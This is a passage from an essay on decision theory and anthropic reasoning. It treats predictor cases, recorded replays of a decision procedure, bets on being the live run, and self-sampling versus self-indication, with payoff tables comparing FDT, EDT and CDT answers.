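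A less reliable predictor doesn't help the critic either, according to the defender. If the agent can already tell what the predictor will say, the prediction has no further connection to her choice. If she can't, the predictor must know something about her choice that she doesn't, perhaps from watching her make similar decisions. Earlier runs of her procedure would then explain the correlation.

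An agent who could read the predictor's code would see the part that chooses between two boxes. To hide this part, the critic next adds a Truth Tester, who reads that code and certifies that it is accurate. The agent can read only the Truth Tester's code. She has excellent evidence that the box matches her, but she never sees the part of the predictor's code that would have handled a different choice.

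In the third example, a certified predictor tells the agent that the way she is about to turn her head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a particular asteroid. She doesn't know the orbit, but from her point of view, her next movement is now linked to it, even though the asteroid has been circling the Sun since long before she was born.

The defender admits that this case is difficult, but gives a similar reply. Because an asteroid is so unlikely to mirror the agent's thoughts, she should suspect that the predictor either worked out how she would turn her head and then looked for an asteroid to fit, or started with the asteroid and looked for a rule connecting its orbit to her movement. Either way, the match depends on a prediction of her, even though the orbit itself was not produced by one.

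An example with payments shows why the two kinds of selection matter. Suppose the agent has learned that turning left goes with an orbit inside the Earth's and turning right with an orbit outside it. She gets $10 if the asteroid's orbit is inside and $1 for turning right. Before the predictor said anything, any asteroid's orbit was equally likely to be inside or outside.

| How the predictor made the match | Turn left | Turn right |
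|---|---|---|
| Fixed the rule, predicted her, then picked an asteroid to fit, with the $10 going by whichever asteroid was picked | $10 | $1 |
| Picked the asteroid, predicted her, then stated a rule to fit | $5 | $6 |

These are the values under FDT. In the top row, a different movement would have led the predictor to name another asteroid. In the bottom row, it would have led to another rule without changing the orbit. The bottom values also apply if the predictor picked the asteroid to fit but the $10 depends on a particular asteroid, identified by its catalogue number. An agent that follows EDT and trusts the rule turns left in every version, since turning left is good evidence that the orbit is inside.

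The defender concedes a problem with this answer. The agent already knows which asteroid the predictor named. When she wonders what she will learn if she turns right, she expects to learn that this same asteroid has an outside orbit. When she asks what would have been different if she had turned right, the answer seems to require a different asteroid or a different rule. The defender at first takes this to show that the two questions have different answers, but then has doubts. Before choosing, the agent can't connect any particular asteroid with either movement, so perhaps she only suspects that some such connection exists. The box already raised the same difficulty, since she can see which box she has. The defender ends by asking what "varies with" would have to mean for the ancestry claim to be true.

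If dependence means correlation given what the agent knows, the asteroid's orbit is a counterexample to the ancestry claim. If it has the meaning FDT requires, the orbit doesn't depend on her choice and the claim survives. The defender is willing to accept this narrower meaning rather than say that an agent could be an asteroid. The ancestry claim then becomes a condition on when an agent should treat something as depending on her. That is useful for someone drawing FDT's graph, but the claim no longer specifies which systems she might be.

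*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that we may be wrong to look for a single correct meaning. Somebody inventing the rules of probability would go astray by worrying too much about which beliefs were objectively correct, and the essay makes a similar point about suppositions. This makes the ancestry claim harder to state, because whether a live run lies in a tape's past is a fact about history. Two people who suppose different things could agree on where the tape came from and still disagree about whether it varies with the agent.

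### Ten outputs from one run

A case with ten outputs shows how much an agent can decide without knowing whether she could be a replay. She makes one choice in a live run, and somebody later plays the recording nine times. All the payments go into the same bank account. Output A pays $10 in the live run and nothing at a replay. Output B pays $4 in the live run and $1 at each replay. The totals are

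```
A:  $10  +  9 × $0   =  $10
B:  $4   +  9 × $1   =  $13
```

So B is better whether or not the replays are instances. If they are, the agent is choosing for all ten, and B earns more. If they are only effects of the live run, B still earns more, because the choice in the live run determines what the recorder stores. A follower of CDT who knows that she is in the live run agrees, since her act causes the later replays. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be at any of the ten and compares the average payment, she gets $1.00 for A and $1.30 for B, which are the totals divided by ten.

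Ignoring the replays because they don't think would be a serious mistake. Someone who did so would compare $10 with $4 and choose A, but B is better if there are more than six replays. With exactly six, A and B are equally good.

It would also be a mistake for her to count outputs that don't depend on hers. Suppose somebody swaps k of the nine replays for rubber stamps that print B and also earn $1 each. A is then worth $10 + k, because the stamps print B whatever she does, while B is still worth $13. The two outputs are worth the same with three stamps, and A is better with four or more. She needs to know how many of the nine outputs depend on hers, which she can find out without a theory of consciousness.

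Whether replays have experiences matters again if the payoff is itself an experience. Suppose A gives the agent ten pleasant minutes after the recorder has stopped. B gives her four pleasant minutes, one of which the recorder captures in full detail, so that each of the nine replays goes through that minute again. If a replay has the experience it reproduces, B leads to 13 pleasant minutes and A to 10. If it doesn't, B leads to only 4. What depends on what is the same in both calculations. Similarly, a participant in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* argues that knowing all her living copies will act as she does wouldn't help the agent decide how much weight to give their well-being.

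### A bet on being the live run

A bookmaker could also offer the agent a bet while the recorder is still running. The ticket costs $0.50 and pays $1 if "you are the live run" is true. Her answer is recorded, so if she accepts, each replay reproduces the offer and her acceptance.

If she is certain that she is the live run, the ticket is worth $1 to her and she expects to gain $0.50. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the ten, it is worth $0.10 and she expects to lose $0.40. So her credence seems to determine whether she should buy the ticket, as long as she considers only this ticket. But the effect on the account also depends on which tickets the bookmaker settles.

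| Tickets the bookmaker settles | What accepting does to the account |
|---|---|
| Only the one from the live run | Gains $0.50 |
| All ten | Loses $4.00 |
| One of the ten, drawn at random | Loses $0.40 on average |

If the bookmaker settles all ten tickets, the live ticket gains $0.50 and the nine from replays lose $0.50 each. An agent who is certain she is live, and considers only one ticket, accepts the bet and loses $4 overall. An agent who also makes the mistake of considering only one ticket, but gives being live a probability of 1/10, refuses the bet even when the bookmaker settles only the live ticket, and so misses a guaranteed $0.50.

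Either agent can avoid her mistake without changing her credence. The agent who is certain she is live can refuse because her answer will also produce nine losing tickets. The agent whose credence in being live is 1/10 can accept because nobody will settle her ticket if she is a replay, so accepting is worth 1/10 × $0.50 = $0.05 to her. Once they know which tickets count, the two agents make the same choices, so we can't infer their credences from their bets.

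If the bookmaker settles the live ticket and m others, the break-even price of a ticket is $1/(1 + m). It is $1 when only the live ticket counts and $0.10 when all ten do. *If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty* argues that probability in such cases depends on how we count bets. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Her best betting odds depend on whether she bets once in the whole experiment or at every waking. *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* takes this essay as a starting point.

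Another participant in that discussion denies that there is any such probability. Suppose a sleeper is perfectly cloned overnight, and one of the two wakes and asks how likely it is that she is the clone. She could repeat the procedure many times and always know which person was her, but nothing implies that she would be the new clone about half the time. If an outsider picks one of the two at random, however, the chance of picking the clone is 1/2. On this view, 1/10 is the right probability for the bookmaker's random draw, and "How likely is it that I am the live run?" has no answer. The view fits the table well, since every figure there follows from the bookmaker's rule.

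### Whether a replay can hold a credence

All this has assumed that a replay might wonder which of the ten runs it is. Having a credence involves acting on it and revising it, as well as storing or stating a number. Someone who gives a probability of 1/10 to being live would pay $0.05 but not $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if she is live, and she would change her mind on learning something relevant. Suppose a technician announces during a replay that this is a replay. A person who heard and believed him would refuse the ticket, but the recorded answer would stay the same, as it would if he said the run was live or raised the price to $5.

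Having a credence seems to require being able to respond differently to different inputs, which a replay cannot do. On this account, only the live run holds a credence, and an agent can reason that if she has one, she must be live. A recording with standby equipment, like Maudlin's Olympia, could react to the technician, but this again raises Maudlin's question of whether unused equipment can make a difference to whether the recording holds a belief.

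The argument doesn't prove that the agent is live. The recording includes her reasoning, so each replay goes through the same steps and reaches the same conclusion. If thinking occurs in a replay, the conclusion is wrong nine times out of ten. She can rely on the conclusion only as far as she can rely on the premise that holding a credence requires alternatives.

One proposal in the online discussion is that the agent should compare herself with everybody who asks the same question. Critics reply that it is unclear who counts as "everybody" and what counts as "asking", and another participant would exclude people who ask but can't do the reasoning. Replays are a borderline case. A replaying machine can reproduce the words of the question through a loudspeaker, and may even reproduce the states that led to them, but nobody could get it to consider a different question.

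Suppose, then, that the agent is unsure, and gives a probability h to the theory that each replay contains a thinker like her. Two well-known rules tell her how confident to be that she is live. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if somebody had picked her at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, she also gives more weight to possibilities that contain more observers. With nine replays, the rules give

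```
self-sampling:     P(live)  =  1 − 0.9h
self-indication:   P(live)  =  1 / (1 + 9h)
```

| Probability that replays think (h) | Live, by self-sampling | Live, by self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If she considers only her own ticket, she pays $0.50 for it when h is below about 56% under self-sampling, or below about 11% under self-indication.

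Self-indication seems the wrong rule for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose she gives the theory a probability of 1 in 100,000 and learns that somebody will play the tape a million times. Self-indication makes her about 91% sure that she is a replay, and equally sure that replays think. But the number of times somebody plays a tape isn't evidence about whether replays think. The rule is easier to defend when the possibilities differ in how many people there are, as when somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to create a clone. Here the physical facts are the same either way, and she is unsure only how to describe them.

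### What "I" refers to

The agent's question may also rest on a mistake about what "I" refers to. One participant in *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* says that an agent who follows FDT is the algorithm, so it is meaningless for her to ask which version she is.

In a more developed form of this view, if there are two exact copies of a person in two rooms that look the same, there is no fact beyond the physical facts about which of the two she is. "I" refers to both until they observe something different, and from then on each can use the word for herself alone. A quantum coin toss is analogous if both results occur in different branches of the universe. Before the person looks, it makes no sense to ask whether she is the one who will see heads or the one who will see tails, since both will have her as their past.

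The view also distinguishes a whole person from the part of her that makes a particular decision. A predictor might easily work out that she will take one box without knowing what she would draw if given a pencil. In that case her decision procedure has run somewhere in the predictor's past, but she, with her memories and moods, has not. A defender of the view would say that the procedure fills the box, and that she is a much longer calculation that includes the procedure. Similarly, if one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and another later uses a different calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, the second calculation includes the first as a step. It would be odd to say that the second person's longer calculation caused whatever the first person did with the answer.

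On this account, the procedure can affect anything that comes after one of its instances, but nothing before the first. Yesterday's live run of the comparer was an instance, and the recording and all its replays come after it. So the procedure controls what they contain, whether or not a replay is also an instance.

The account of "I" is less helpful with that decision. If a replay is an instance, "I" refers to all ten runs until somebody tells one of them something different, which nobody can do with a replay. If it isn't, "I" refers only to the live run. To apply the account, the agent must first know which systems carry out the procedure. The example of copies in two rooms doesn't settle this, because everyone agrees that both copies carry it out. Someone who identifies with her whole self might also feel that the dispute is only about how best to use a word.

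If "I" does refer to all ten, the bookmaker's condition "you are the live run" has no definite meaning until he adds a rule. He can write the time of issue on each ticket and pay those issued at the time of the live run. The agent can then work out how accepting will change her account from only the number of tickets he will settle and the fact that they all have her answer on them.
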